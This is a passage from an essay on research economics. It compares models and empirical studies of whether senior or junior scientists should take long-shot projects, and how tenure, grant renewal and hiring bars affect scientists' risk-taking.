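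Two later models add uncertainty. In one, *A Stochastic Life Cycle Model of Academic Research and Patent Licensing* (Jensen and Pham, 2011), effort and existing knowledge both make a researcher's stock of knowledge more likely to grow in a given period, but growth isn't guaranteed. Each success raises the stock by one step, whichever kind of research produced it, so the researcher never chooses between a likely small success and an unlikely large one.

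*Life-Cycle, Effort and Academic Deadwood* (Chen and Zoega, 2010) models a professor deciding whether to keep doing research. Her productivity drifts over time and varies randomly. Research is tiring, but it earns her extra pay in proportion to her output, and if she stops she cannot start again. She should keep going for a while even when the pay no longer makes up for the effort, because her productivity may recover. This is option value again, and the more uncertain her future productivity is, the worse a slump she is willing to endure.

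If productivity tends to grow over time, the same slump is more likely to end an older professor's research than a younger one's, because the older professor has fewer years in which to recover and benefit from later successes. So although a permanent job protects Ruth's salary after a failure, her research may recover less well than that of someone with thirty years ahead. The model is about whether to do research, though, and one failed project need not reduce a professor's general productivity.

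In *The Economics of Science*, a survey of the field, Stephan (1996) herself later concluded that the human capital model is "not up to the task" of explaining scientific careers, because discovery also depends on resources. As Feichtinger and colleagues report her argument, the model cannot explain why scientists who started at the same time end up with such unequal output. They cite a count of nineteenth-century physics papers in which about 6 percent of the authors wrote half the papers. A model in which everyone accumulates skill in the same way and slows down near retirement would predict much more equal output.

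Later researchers have tried to answer the criticism. Agarwal and Ohyama (2012) added differences in access to physical capital, such as laboratories and equipment, and a process that matches scientists to jobs. Feichtinger and colleagues rely on reputation and the threshold, which can lead two scientists who begin with almost the same knowledge to very different careers. But in their model two scientists who are identical at the start always have identical careers, so luck plays no part in the inequality. This is a serious omission in a field where many projects are unlikely to succeed, because one early success can bring the grants and staff that make the next one more likely.

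Stephan's point also affects how many of Ruth's eight papers would be lost if she worked on something else. All of them would be lost if they reflect her skill alone, but some would still appear if they depend partly on a well-funded team.

### Who should take the long shot

To compare the two researchers, let V be the value of success, measured in ordinary papers. Let ps and pj be the chances that the senior and the junior researcher would succeed, and cs and cj the ordinary output each would give up by trying. Suppose that only one of them can make the attempt, perhaps because there is only one grant.

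If the senior researcher tries, the expected total is V × ps from the long shot plus cj from the junior researcher's ordinary work. If the junior researcher tries, it is V × pj + cs. The senior researcher should therefore take the long shot only if

V × (ps − pj) > cs − cj

The left side is what her better odds are worth, and the right side is the extra ordinary work the field loses by using her time instead of his. In an invented example, a success is worth 100 papers, and the senior researcher has a 6 percent chance of achieving it while the junior researcher has a 3 percent chance. She would give up five papers of ordinary work to make the attempt, and he would give up one. Her better odds are worth three papers, but the field would lose four more papers of ordinary work by using her time, so he should make the attempt. His expected net gain is 3 − 1 = 2 papers, and hers is 6 − 5 = 1.

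Her chance of success is twice his and the attempt is still worthwhile for her, but the field does better if she continues her existing work. The same is true when Ruth's chance is 10 percent and Tomas's is 5. If only one of them can try, it should be Tomas, because his net gain is three papers and hers is two.

The answer depends heavily on V, as the same illustration shows when only the size of the prize changes:

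| Value of success, in papers | Senior researcher's net gain | Junior researcher's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | 7 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 29 |

The two are equal when success is worth about 133 papers. Below that, the higher cost of the senior researcher's time outweighs her better odds, and above it her odds matter more. For a prize worth a thousand papers, an advantage of 0.4 percentage points would make up for the whole difference in cost, and nobody can tell a 3 percent chance from a 3.4 percent chance in advance. The opportunity cost argument is therefore most useful for moderately ambitious projects. For the most ambitious ones, including those that urgency makes more valuable, the choice depends on a judgment about whose odds are better.

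If experience has raised a senior researcher's chance of success and her ordinary output by the same factor, the cost of her time does not count against her, as in the race to decipher an ancient script. In the illustration, experience has multiplied her ordinary output by five but her chance of success by only two. A 7 percent chance would make the two researchers equal, and anything higher would favor her, so she would not need a fivefold advantage.

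If both try and their attempts would fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8.8 percent. Together they would give up six papers, for a net gain of 2.8, compared with 2 from his attempt alone. But if the main danger is that the idea itself is wrong, a second attempt adds much less. In the extreme case, where he could succeed only if she would too, the pair has the same 6 percent chance that she has alone, and the net gain is zero. A funder who can afford both attempts should consider why the project might fail as well as who is most likely to make it work.

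The rule also leaves out what researchers learn from a failed attempt, which human capital theory can account for. This learning gives the junior researcher a large advantage only if it lasts. Suppose two years on the project would give either researcher a skill worth a tenth of a paper a year. If the skill lasted, it would be worth three papers to the junior researcher, who has 30 years left, and one paper to the senior researcher, who has 10. If it faded by 20 percent a year, as knowledge does in the examples of Feichtinger and colleagues, it would be worth 0.5 papers to the junior researcher and 0.43 to the senior one.

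### The senior researcher's odds

Experience could improve the odds of a long shot. A researcher who has seen many projects fail may choose a better version of the idea, or recognize sooner that an approach will not work. In Jensen and Pham's model, the chance of success is x/(1 + x), where x is the researcher's effort multiplied by a factor that grows with her knowledge. Doubling that factor raises a 3 percent chance to 5.8 percent, but a 90 percent chance only to about 95 percent. If research works like this, experience improves the odds by a larger proportion on long shots than on safe projects. Jensen and Pham chose the formula for convenience and did not estimate it from data.

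Comparisons between groups of scientists also reflect selection. Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, examined 5.6 million biomedical papers and found that scientists who remain active late in their careers are more able, on average, than young researchers. The less able have mostly stopped publishing. An active senior scientist is therefore likely to have better odds of success than a randomly chosen newcomer, even if experience itself adds nothing. This is less useful to a funder choosing between two people with track records, because the funder may already know that the younger one is unusually good.

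Other evidence favors younger scientists. In *How Economics Shapes Science*, Stephan (2012) summarizes her research with Levin, which found that exceptional contributions are more likely to come from younger scientists, though they need not be extremely young. Yu and colleagues found that the average quality of a scientist's papers declines over their career. Neither finding measures ps or pj directly. Young scientists might make more exceptional contributions because they attempt more ambitious projects, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

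Resources may matter more than judgment or age. If Ruth's odds are better because she has money, equipment and technicians, the advantage belongs to her laboratory, and she can lend it. In the illustration, suppose that giving the junior researcher access to the senior researcher's equipment raised his chance from 3 to 5 percent but meant her group published one fewer paper. His attempt would then have a net gain of three papers, more than either researcher could achieve separately. Lending makes less sense if her advantage is judgment that she cannot easily pass on.

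### Lowering the cost

The cost of a senior researcher's time is the work that would not happen without her, which can be much less than the work that carries her name. Yu and colleagues explain that in biomedical research, the last author on a paper usually leads the laboratory and provides direction and resources. The first author, often a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, carries out the research and writes the paper under supervision. If three of the senior researcher's five papers would appear without her, she gives up only two by taking the long shot. Her net gain rises from one paper to four, and she becomes the better choice to take it.

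She could instead delegate the long shot to the junior researcher and spend a tenth of her time guiding him. She would give up half a paper and he would give up one. If her guidance raised his chance of success from 3 percent to 5, the net gain would be 3.5 papers. This would be better than his working alone as long as her help raised his chance by more than half a percentage point. It may be the best arrangement when judgment about direction takes little time and matters a great deal.

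These calculations can easily count the same work twice. If Tomas is a member of Ruth's team, his two papers may already be among her eight. Moving him to the long shot then lowers her output as well as his, and moving her may leave him without a supervisor. The calculations should compare what the whole group would produce under each arrangement.

A senior researcher also gives up less by taking a risk if her ordinary output declines. In the illustration, the two researchers are equally good choices if she would give up four papers instead of five, and she is the better choice if she would give up fewer than four. But the decline may come late or not at all. Yu and colleagues found that the number of papers a biomedical scientist publishes peaks at 21 to 25 years of experience, so someone like Ruth would be close to the point in her career when she would give up the most papers. A review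 by Stroebe (2014), *The Graying of Academia*, found that early studies usually showed productivity falling after the age of 40 to 45, while more recent studies did not.

The reason for a decline in output also matters. If Ruth publishes less because committees and teaching have taken her time, an hour she gets back for research may be as productive as ever, and a long shot is a good use of it. If she publishes less because she has stopped following her field, her odds on the new project have probably fallen too. In Levin and Stephan's model, she has less to gain financially from research. If that is the reason, assigning her to a long shot may displace less other work than assigning anyone else, but she may have little private reason to accept unless she enjoys the puzzle or cares how people will remember her work.

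## Reward models in which early-career scientists play safe

The slot-machine problem can also support the opposite advice. In *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?*, Hogg (2009) recalls that when he was a student in the 1990s, the astrophysicist Roger Blandford asked him where the young radicals were. Cosmologists over 60 were much more likely than those under 40 to consider strange ideas about the universe fairly.

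Hogg compares a researcher deciding what to work on each morning to a gambler choosing among far more slot machines than he will ever have time to play. The right choice depends on what the gambler needs the winnings for. Young scientists need a PhD, a postdoctoral post, a faculty job or tenure within a few years, so Hogg thinks they should tolerate less risk than older colleagues and discount later payoffs more heavily. Someone who spends years testing an alternative theory of gravity, for example, may do beautiful physics that few people cite.

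Hogg and Miller disagree mainly about the horizon. Suppose Tomas has a four-year contract, enough for two tries of two years each, and is considering a new line of research with a spread of three papers. If he counts the 30 years left in his career, the index implies that he should give up as many as 3.2 papers in the first try. If he counts only the two tries in his contract, it implies about 0.8. Ruth, who has ten years until retirement, should give up as many as 1.9. Tomas should therefore take more risk than Ruth if he counts his whole career, but less if he counts only his contract.

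But his career can continue after the contract. If he gets the next job, he can use what he learned for decades, and whether he gets it depends partly on the project he chooses. The slot-machine problem doesn't include choices that affect the player's horizon.

Hogg's account is also weak evidence that young scientists are cautious. It is based on one field in one decade, and he adds that by 2009 many young cosmologists were working on very speculative ideas, including a search for signs that our universe had collided with another.

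In University Affairs' *Scientists can't take risks until they are in their 40s*, a junior group leader at the Cambridge Stem Cell Institute describes how short funding periods discourage risk. Everyone on the floor depended on outside grants of four to five years to pay their own salaries and their staff's. The group leader pursued a risky combination of biophysics and stem cell biology only after winning additional funding and two more years, and says it would have been "absolutely silly" to try it otherwise. Students in three- to four-year PhD programs faced the same pressure to get a safe, publishable result first.

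### Hidden effort and hidden risk

Tomas's problem would be smaller if a failed project hurt his career less. Scientists largely decide among themselves who gets jobs and prestige, so Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, ask why scientists don't reduce the penalty for failure. They argue that other scientists can't tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because the researcher put in too little effort.

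In their model, each scientist does one project and makes two choices, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Risk, r, is the chance that the project yields nothing publishable even if she works as hard as she can. Effort, e, is how hard she works. Riskier projects produce more valuable papers when they succeed, and they are no more tiring than safe ones. The scientific community sees only the value of the resulting paper, v, which is zero if there is none, so it can base her reward, w(v), only on that. Her payoff is

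payoff = average of u(w(v)) − c(e)

where u is the satisfaction she gets from a reward and c is the cost of effort. She has no dislike of scientific risk as such, but she dislikes an uncertain livelihood, so doubling her reward less than doubles her satisfaction.

In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, the chance of publishing is e × (1 − r) and the average value of a published paper is r. The average scientific value of a project is therefore

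s = e × r × (1 − r)

This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when e is 1 and r is one half. Satisfaction is the square root of the reward, the disutility of effort is 0.1 × e², and the community receives rewards from the public equal to the science it produces.

If everyone could see how hard scientists worked, the community could promise each hard-working scientist a reward of 0.25 whatever the outcome. Her payoff would be √0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4. Because her reward would be guaranteed, she would have no reason to avoid the risk that is best for science, even if nobody could see how much risk she took.

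When effort is hidden, a guaranteed reward gives a scientist no reason to work, so the community has to reward publication more than failure. But if every publication earned the same reward, she would take no risk (r = 0) and write a paper that was certain to be published and, in this example, worth nothing. The community must therefore also reward better papers more, which makes her income even less certain. A failed project is good evidence that she took a risk but poor evidence of how hard she worked, so any reward for failure that encourages risk-taking also encourages her to work less.

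Gross and Bergstrom compare the rewards scientists would choose for themselves with those chosen by an imaginary planner who cares first about scientific output. They give the output figures and the payoff of 0.40, and the other entries follow from their formulas.

| | Scientists set the rewards | Planner sets the rewards | Everyone can see effort and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk chosen | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
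| Effort chosen | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Average scientific value | 0.203 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward for a failed project | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Reward for a paper of value 1 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Scientist's payoff | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Scientists who set their own rewards produce about a fifth less than they would under the planner's scheme, but they are better off because their incomes are more even. They would vote against that scheme even though they know it would speed up science.

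Gross and Bergstrom proved that the community always settles for too little risk when effort changes only the chance of publishing. They found the same result in a numerical example where effort also improves the quality of papers, but they have no general proof for that case. They suggest that the tension between motivating effort and encouraging risk explains why funders run special programs for risky research and still ask applicants what they published with their last grant. If funders can verify only results, this combination may be a reasonable compromise.

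### What hidden effort implies about career stage

All the scientists in this model are identical and each does one project, so the model has no career stages. It explains why a whole profession might be too cautious. Gross and Bergstrom leave differences between scientists to later work, noting that a scientist's record gradually shows others how able she is, which would further complicate the rewards.

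Their example can still show what a secure income would change. Under the planner's rewards, a scientist receives 0.25 on average, but she dislikes the uncertainty enough that she would accept a certain 0.13 instead. If she also had a guaranteed salary of 1, she would want a certain 0.21 in place of the same uncertain rewards, because a failure would no longer leave her with almost nothing. Left to choose for herself, she would then take slightly more risk than the planner wants, with r at about 0.6.

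She would also work less than half as hard, since the extra reward for a paper matters less to someone who is comfortable. On this reasoning, Ruth's permanent job should make her bolder than Tomas but may also give her less reason to finish what she starts. Whether tenure has these effects is an empirical question. The example leaves out curiosity, which can keep a secure scientist working without any reward.

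In the model, Ruth can see how hard Tomas works, so she could help protect him by telling hiring committees. If they believed her, a failed project would harm his reputation less. Gross and Bergstrom are doubtful, because they think academic supervisors mostly reward people according to what the wider community thinks of their results. Their argument is weaker for an employer that hires researchers for its own purposes and can judge their work directly. They also exclude very large projects from their argument, such as those in space exploration and high-energy physics, where coordinating huge teams makes effort visible.

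### Clearing a hiring bar

In this model, rewards rise smoothly with a paper's value. A hiring decision is closer to pass or fail, which can lead a cautious person to take large risks.

Suppose a committee will give a permanent job to anyone who has produced the equivalent of five papers by the end of a contract. Each candidate can choose safe work, whose results have a spread of one paper, or risky work with the same average and a spread of four. If results follow a bell curve, their chances of getting the job are:

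| Papers expected | Chance with safe work | Chance with risky work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 31% |
| 4 | 16% | 40% |
| 6 | 84% | 60% |
| 8 | over 99% | 77% |
| 15 | over 99% | 99% |

A candidate who expects six papers is above the bar, so more variation in her output can only lower her chance of clearing it. She should refuse a risky project unless it would yield at least nine papers on average, 50% more than her safe work. A candidate who expects four papers will probably fail if he plays safe, so more variation helps him. He should accept a risky project even if it would yield only slightly more than one paper on average. A candidate who expects fifteen papers can choose either kind of project. The field can lose a good project when the six-paper candidate refuses, and most of the four-paper candidate's ordinary output when he accepts.

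Hogg's advice therefore suits young scientists with good prospects better than those who are likely to miss out on a job. If twenty candidates apply for each post, the bar may be so high that most of them are below it, and those candidates are unlikely to get a job by playing safe. Many early-career scientists may be in that position, perhaps without knowing it, since people tend to overestimate their own chances.

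Even so, a pass-or-fail bar is a poor way to encourage long shots, because it gives no extra credit for clearing the bar by a wide margin. Suppose a candidate needs five papers to get a job and will produce four on average whichever project he chooses. His best possible project has an 80 percent chance of yielding exactly five papers and otherwise yields none. A project with a 4 percent chance of yielding a hundred papers has the same average but is far less likely to get him the job. He should therefore take a risk, but on a project that would yield just enough papers if it succeeded. Only a candidate who has almost no chance by other means would choose the deception test to get the job.

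Scientists who can produce more than their next job requires can also spend the spare time on risky work. If Tomas needed only one paper for his next job and could reliably write two, he could spend half his time on the deception test without endangering his career. The second grant did something similar for the group leader in Cambridge by paying for risky work alongside a safe program. The weakness is that a project given half the time may have less than half the chance of success.

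### Reputation among investment managers

Most of the research on how career concerns affect risk-taking comes from finance, where results are easier to measure. *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) followed 453 managers, each in sole charge of an American stock fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. It counted managers as terminated if they left the fund and then either disappeared from the industry's database or managed less money elsewhere. By this definition, which may include some managers who left by choice, 15.5 percent were terminated in an average year.

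Poor returns raised the risk of losing the job more for younger managers. When a manager's return, adjusted for market risk, was ten percentage points below the average manager's, the probability of losing the job rose by about 7 percentage points for a manager of average age (about 44) and by 14 points for one ten years younger.

Among managers under 45, each ten percentage points of return below the market raised the chance of termination by about 17 points, while each ten points above it lowered the chance by only about 3. A gamble with even odds of finishing ten points above or below the market would therefore raise a young manager's risk of termination by about 7 points on average. For older managers, the estimated effects of gains and losses were both small and didn't differ significantly, so the same gamble would leave their risk almost unchanged.

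Unusual portfolios also put young managers' jobs at greater risk. When a 35-year-old trailed the market, his chance of termination was 4.5 percentage points higher if his mix of industries was one standard deviation further from the typical fund's, on top of the effect of the poor return itself. When he beat the market, the estimated increase was 2 points, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Younger managers held more conventional portfolios and took less of the risk that comes from departing from the market.

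This supports Hogg's prediction in a setting where incentives can be measured. Chevalier and Ellison point out that fund companies may have learned more about older managers, so one bad year changes their opinion less, or that older managers may be entrenched. Either explanation could apply to scientists. The comparison is less close in other ways, since a fund's returns arrive every month, while a research project may produce nothing visible for years.

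The hiring-bar model predicts that people far above or below the bar will take more risks than people just above it. Chevalier and Ellison describe a model by Zwiebel (1995) with a similar result, in which average managers stay conventional to avoid losing their jobs while very good or very bad ones may not. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk-Taking* finds that, in a large sample, managers who had done much better or much worse than their peers were more likely to increase their risk than those in between. It also predicts that, other things being equal, managers take less risk as the danger of losing their jobs rises, so a manager who is far behind may have reasons both to take more risk and to take less.

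The classic model in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) predicts the opposite for the young. A manager invests in a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, she exaggerates her own information, because a bold move suggests that she knows something others don't. Later she becomes too conservative, ignoring new information that ought to change her mind, because changing her investments would suggest that her earlier judgment was poor. Both effects come entirely from other people trying to judge her ability, and don't depend on how rewards rise with performance.

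The two views are compatible if observers see different things. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the community sees only results, and a failure looks bad. In Prendergast and Stole's, observers see the decision itself, and a bold one looks good before its outcome is known. Scientists face both kinds of judgment, since a newcomer can present a bold idea in a job talk or research proposal, but a publication list shows only what worked. A young scientist might therefore gain by proposing ambitious research and then quietly doing something safer.

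In the reputation model, a veteran who changes course also risks her reputation, which the opportunity-cost calculations leave out. Ruth may hesitate to abandon her field for the deception test because the move would suggest that she had spent years on the wrong problem. Once she had started the test, the same concern could make her persist with it too long. However, boldness in Prendergast and Stole's model means overreacting to private information, not choosing a project with a small chance of a large result.

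### Risk and the renewal of NIH grants

The best evidence from science itself concerns scientists who already run laboratories. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 grant periods and 37,222 investigators from 1980 to 2015. The grants were R01s, the main research grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At the end of each period, an investigator can apply for renewal, and expert reviewers judge the application against others. About 45 percent of the periods ended in renewal.

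Azoulay and Greenblatt used four measures of a project's risk, based on the papers a grant produced, because no single number captures risk. They measured how far apart the grant's most and least cited papers ranked, and how disruptive its most disruptive paper was. A paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on. They also measured how far the investigator had moved from her previous topics ("pivoting") and how much her topics differed from those of other NIH grantees in the same area ("standing out").

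They then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, adjusting for the investigator's age, past citations and funding, the institution, the year and the review panel. On every measure, the riskier grants were less likely to be renewed. The table also compares early-stage investigators, those within ten years of their final research degree or clinical training, with everyone else.

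| Measure of risk | Renewal rate of riskiest tenth, compared with safest tenth | Penalty for early-stage investigators, compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of citations | 9.5 points lower | About two-thirds larger |
| Disruption | 11.1 points lower | About two-fifths larger |
| Pivoting | 6.9 points lower | No clear difference |
| Standing out | 4.0 points lower | Nearly twice as large |

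The penalty for standing out appeared to vanish for members of the National Academy of Sciences, an elite body of American researchers. Among members, working on unusual topics was associated with higher renewal rates, but estimates on the other measures were too imprecise to show a clear difference.

This pattern matches the models in which one poor or uneven result does the most damage to people without an established reputation. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the opposite pattern would be better for society. Reviewers know least about newcomers, so a newcomer's risky project has more option value, and funders should be more willing to keep funding it.

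Azoulay and Greenblatt also found signs that reviewers were too strict with risky projects. If reviewers demand more of risky projects, the ones that get through should be better. Among the grants that won renewal, papers from the riskiest tenth generally attracted more citations in patents than papers from the middle of the range, about twice as many when risk was measured by disruption. This test is suggestive at most, because it compares averages, while policy should depend on the quality of the projects that only just failed. On the citation-spread measure, the advantage disappeared once they adjusted for the quantity and quality of the papers from the grant.

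The link between risk and renewal is a correlation. Azoulay and Greenblatt could not see rejected applications or the text of proposals, so they inferred risk from results. An uneven set of papers may come from a bold plan or a badly run one, and reviewers also have trouble telling these apart. Some investigators may not have applied for renewal, and the data omit projects that yielded no papers, which probably makes the measured penalty too small. Adjusting for the number and quality of papers shrank several penalties and removed the penalty entirely for the most disruptive tenth of grants.

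Novel work, measured by new combinations of topics, was more likely to win renewal. But in the study of European Research Council applicants, a record of novelty counted against early-career scientists at less prestigious hosts. The two studies use different measures and cover different funders, and the NIH comparison includes only people who had already won a grant. Its average investigator was almost nineteen years past the final degree. The results therefore describe the pressures on a young laboratory head better than those on someone like Tomas, who does not yet run a laboratory.

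### If funders forgave failure

These models and studies help explain why a young scientist might avoid a long shot that is good for the world. Suppose Tomas has an 80 percent chance of another post if he writes his two ordinary papers, a 20 percent chance if he has nothing to show, and a 100 percent chance if the deception test works. Trying the test would gain the field three papers on average. But because it has a one-in-twenty chance of success, it would lower his chance of another post from 80 percent to 24 percent, and he would probably lose his career.

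A funder could change that by promising him two more years of salary if the project failed. It would have to pay nineteen times out of twenty, which would nearly double the cost of the attempt, although he would write about two ordinary papers in the extra time. Hidden effort would still be a problem, because the promise would also pay someone who had done nothing. A funder with a few dozen researchers can deal with this by reading their code and notes and talking to them regularly, but a whole discipline cannot.

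Franzoni and Stephan quote James Rothman, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, on the value of this kind of patience. He said he had "five years of failure, really" before his first sign of success, and was grateful to have started in the early 1970s, when, in his view, the American government took bigger risks on young scientists. One laureate's experience can't show how often such patience leads to success, because people who leave science after five years of failure are rarely interviewed about it.

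If Tomas faced no penalty for failure, his fear of losing his job would no longer be a reason to give the project to Ruth. The choice would then depend on their odds of success, the work each would give up, and what each could still learn and use. The reward models do not estimate any of these. Franzoni and Stephan note that earlier correlational research suggests scientists without tenure may avoid risk while those in stable posts may embrace it. Even if that is right, it would show how scientists respond to their contracts, and the same pattern could occur in a field where untenured scientists were the better people to take the risk.

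## What happens to risk-taking after tenure

Experience, years left to work and job security change together over most of a career, but tenure changes job security almost on its own. After a fixed probationary period, an American university either gives an assistant professor a job for life or makes her leave. The day after she gets tenure, she has the same skills and almost the same number of years left, but she can no longer lose her job over a failed project.

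If fear of losing her job was holding a scientist back, her projects should become riskier soon after she gets tenure. Miller's job-matching model and the human capital models leave out job security, so they predict no sudden change. If Hogg is right that young scientists plan only as far as their next job, the sudden change should be large, because tenure extends their planning horizon to the end of their careers.

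Comparing scientists' work before and after tenure does not isolate the effect of tenure on risk-taking. Universities give tenure to people who have recently done well, and those people then usually get more committee work. Many candidates can guess the decision in advance. Papers also appear long after scientists choose their projects, so a change in what they work on would show up in print late and over several years.

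### Twelve thousand professors

The largest study of the question is *Tenure and Research Trajectories* by Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), which PNAS published in 2025. They used yearly rosters of about 314,000 American professors from 2011 to 2020 to find people whose title changed from assistant to associate professor, which is usually when tenure comes. They kept those promoted between 2012 and 2015 so that they could follow everyone for five years before and after. They left out people with very short or very long paths to tenure, the humanities, and particle physics, which was also the exception in Levin and Stephan's data. That left 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines.

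They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its subfield and year. To measure novelty, they looked at the pairs of journals in each paper's reference list. They counted a paper as novel if scientists cited at least about a tenth of its pairs together less often than expected by chance.

Citation habits change over time, so they also used a second measure, which compares a paper only with others from the same subfield and year. The commonness of a pair of journals i and j is

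C = (Nij × N) / (Ni × Nj)

where Nij is the number of times the pair appears in reference lists, Ni and Nj are the numbers of pairs that include each journal, and N is the number of all pairs. Suppose a subfield's papers contain 1,000 pairs, of which 50 include one journal and 40 include the other. Chance alone would put the two together twice. If they appear together only once, C is 0.5, and the pair is unusual. On this measure, a paper is novel if its rarest pairs place it in the top tenth of its subfield that year.

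Publication rates rose steeply during probation and peaked the year before tenure. They then stayed near the peak in ten disciplines, including biology, chemistry and physics, but fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. The first ten generally organize research in laboratories, with large teams and outside grants, while the other five mostly don't. In Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Tripodi suggests that teams and steady funding keep laboratory output high. A laboratory head's paper count therefore reflects her group's work more than her own effort. Very few people in any discipline stopped publishing.

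Hits made up a smaller share of professors' papers after tenure, and their number generally fell too. The most cited paper a professor published in the eleven years studied also tended to come before tenure. That result held when Tripodi and colleagues counted only papers with the professor as last author, so collaborations with former supervisors don't explain it.

Novelty, by contrast, rose slightly after tenure. Comparing each professor's papers before and after tenure, and adjusting for subfield, the researchers estimated that a paper was 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel after tenure. Adjusting for the journal instead of the subfield reduced the figure to 0.7 points. The professors averaged about 32 papers each over the eleven years, so the larger estimate amounts to roughly one extra novel paper for every four professors in the five years after tenure. Kellogg Insight's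 *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), an article from the business school where several of the researchers work, states that professors almost always published their most novel article after tenure. The research paper supports only the weaker claim that this happened more often than chance would predict.

About two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one. Nearly all kept at least one topic from before. These figures would be more informative with a comparison group of people without tenure, since scientists start new topics at every career stage. The decline in papers on old topics, which occurred after tenure in every discipline, is more informative. Laboratory fields kept up their output only because papers on new topics made up for that decline.

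### Was it the date?

Researchers' output changes with age whatever their contract, so Tripodi and colleagues tested whether tenure itself mattered. In one check, they grouped professors by how long after the PhD they received tenure, from 6 years to 14. In every group, output rose until the tenure year and then leveled off. If age drove the pattern, output would have leveled off the same number of years after the PhD in every group.

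The other check used people without tenure as comparison groups. They were graduates of similar American PhD programs from the same years who had not received tenure, had moved to Europe, or worked for American government agencies such as the national laboratories. At two large universities, the researchers could also compare professors with colleagues in jobs that never lead to tenure. Output changed smoothly in all these groups, with no break like the one at tenure.

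Both checks concern the number of papers. Tripodi and colleagues report that novelty rises over the period, with "no obvious sharp break at tenure". Slow publication could make a real jump look gradual, but novelty would also rise gradually if professors took more risks as they gained experience. The evidence that tenure changes how much people publish is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes them take more risks.

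The checks also do not rule out selection. Someone who has several successes early gets tenure early, so her record will peak near her tenure date whether or not tenure changed her behavior. Scientists in a national laboratory have no such date, and we would not expect their records to peak together. Tripodi and colleagues describe their results as correlations and say that people who enter the tenure track are a selected group.

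### Economists over ten years

The best-known earlier study, *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, 2018), reached a less favorable conclusion. It collected the employment records of everyone who passed through 50 leading American economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014, and followed the 980 people with at least five years of data before tenure and ten years after. It credited each author of an N-author paper with 1/N of a paper. It called a paper a "homerun" if it was among the 10 percent most cited of its year, and a "bomb" if it was among the 10 percent least cited.

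| | Tripodi and colleagues | Brogaard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 12,611 in 15 disciplines | 980 in economics and finance |
| Year of tenure | 2012 to 2015 | Before 2004 |
| Years followed after tenure | 5 | 10 |
| Papers per year after tenure | Steady in ten disciplines, falling in five | Down about 30% in two years, then 15% more over the next eight |
| Highly cited papers | Top 5%, a smaller share after tenure | Top 10%, down from 20% of papers at tenure to 15% ten years later |
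| New directions | Slightly more novel papers, and new topics for most | No clear rise in new coauthors, journals or subject areas |

Brogaard and colleagues expected some of the early fall, because tenure follows success. They therefore base their argument on the second to the tenth year after tenure, when the number of homeruns fell by 35 percent and the number of bombs rose by 35 percent. The declines were the same size for people who had started at the ten most prestigious departments. They were also the same size for papers that had at least ten years to attract citations, so slow recognition of original work is unlikely to explain them. Slow recognition could matter more in the newer study, where papers from 2020 had at most four years to attract attention.

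"Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?" considers whether committee work explains why the share of homeruns (very highly cited papers) falls after tenure. It argues that a busy professor would drop her weakest projects first, which should have raised that share. But she might instead drop the most demanding ones, since easy papers are easier to fit between meetings. The paper concludes that economists take fewer risks after tenure. It defines risk-taking broadly, to include choosing harder topics and promoting new papers at conferences.

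### Why hits become rarer

Tripodi and colleagues interpret fewer hits together with more novelty as a sign of bolder research that fails more often, while Brogaard and colleagues interpret fewer hits as a sign of caution. The number of poorly cited papers helps decide between these interpretations, because risk should affect the number of both hits and poorly cited papers.

Suppose that paper quality follows a bell curve and that citations reflect quality. Suppose also that before tenure, a professor's papers match those of her field, so a tenth fall in the field's top tenth and a tenth in its bottom tenth. The table shows how various changes after tenure would affect these shares.

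| Change after tenure | Papers in the top tenth | Papers in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Spread a fifth larger | 14% | 14% |
| Spread a fifth smaller | 5% | 5% |
| Average lower by a quarter of a spread | 6% | 15% |
| Spread a fifth larger and average lower by 0.4 spreads | 8% | 23% |

A change in risk-taking alone would move the numbers of homeruns and bombs in the same direction. After tenure, economists had fewer homeruns and more bombs, so the average quality of their papers must have fallen. Their total output also shrank, so bombs as a share of their papers rose by nearly 60 percent. Greater risk-taking can be part of the explanation only if the riskier projects were also worse on average, at least as other economists judged them.

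Brogaard and colleagues' interpretation could still be right if the bottom tenth consists largely of safe papers that nobody needed, since citations don't distinguish an ambitious failure from a paper that was never ambitious. Successful long shots might also be too rare for either study to detect. Brogaard and colleagues found similar declines in the top 5 percent of papers, but reaching the top 5 percent is still far easier than succeeding at something like Tomas and Ruth's deception test.

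If professors worked less after tenure, that would lower the average directly and explain why output fell most clearly in fields where they do much of the work themselves. It explains less in the laboratory fields, where most professors published more per year after tenure than before. Committee work could have the same effects, and neither study measured hours.

Selection could produce a large drop in the hit rate after tenure even if nobody changed. Suppose every assistant professor writes ten papers during probation, each paper has a 10 percent chance of being a hit, and the university gives tenure to anyone with at least one hit. About 65 percent get tenure. On average, 15 percent of their papers from probation were hits, because the rule has removed everyone with none. After tenure, their rate returns to 10 percent, so a researcher who studied only tenured professors would see it fall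 by a third. The rule would also put most people's best paper before tenure, which is the pattern Tripodi and colleagues found.

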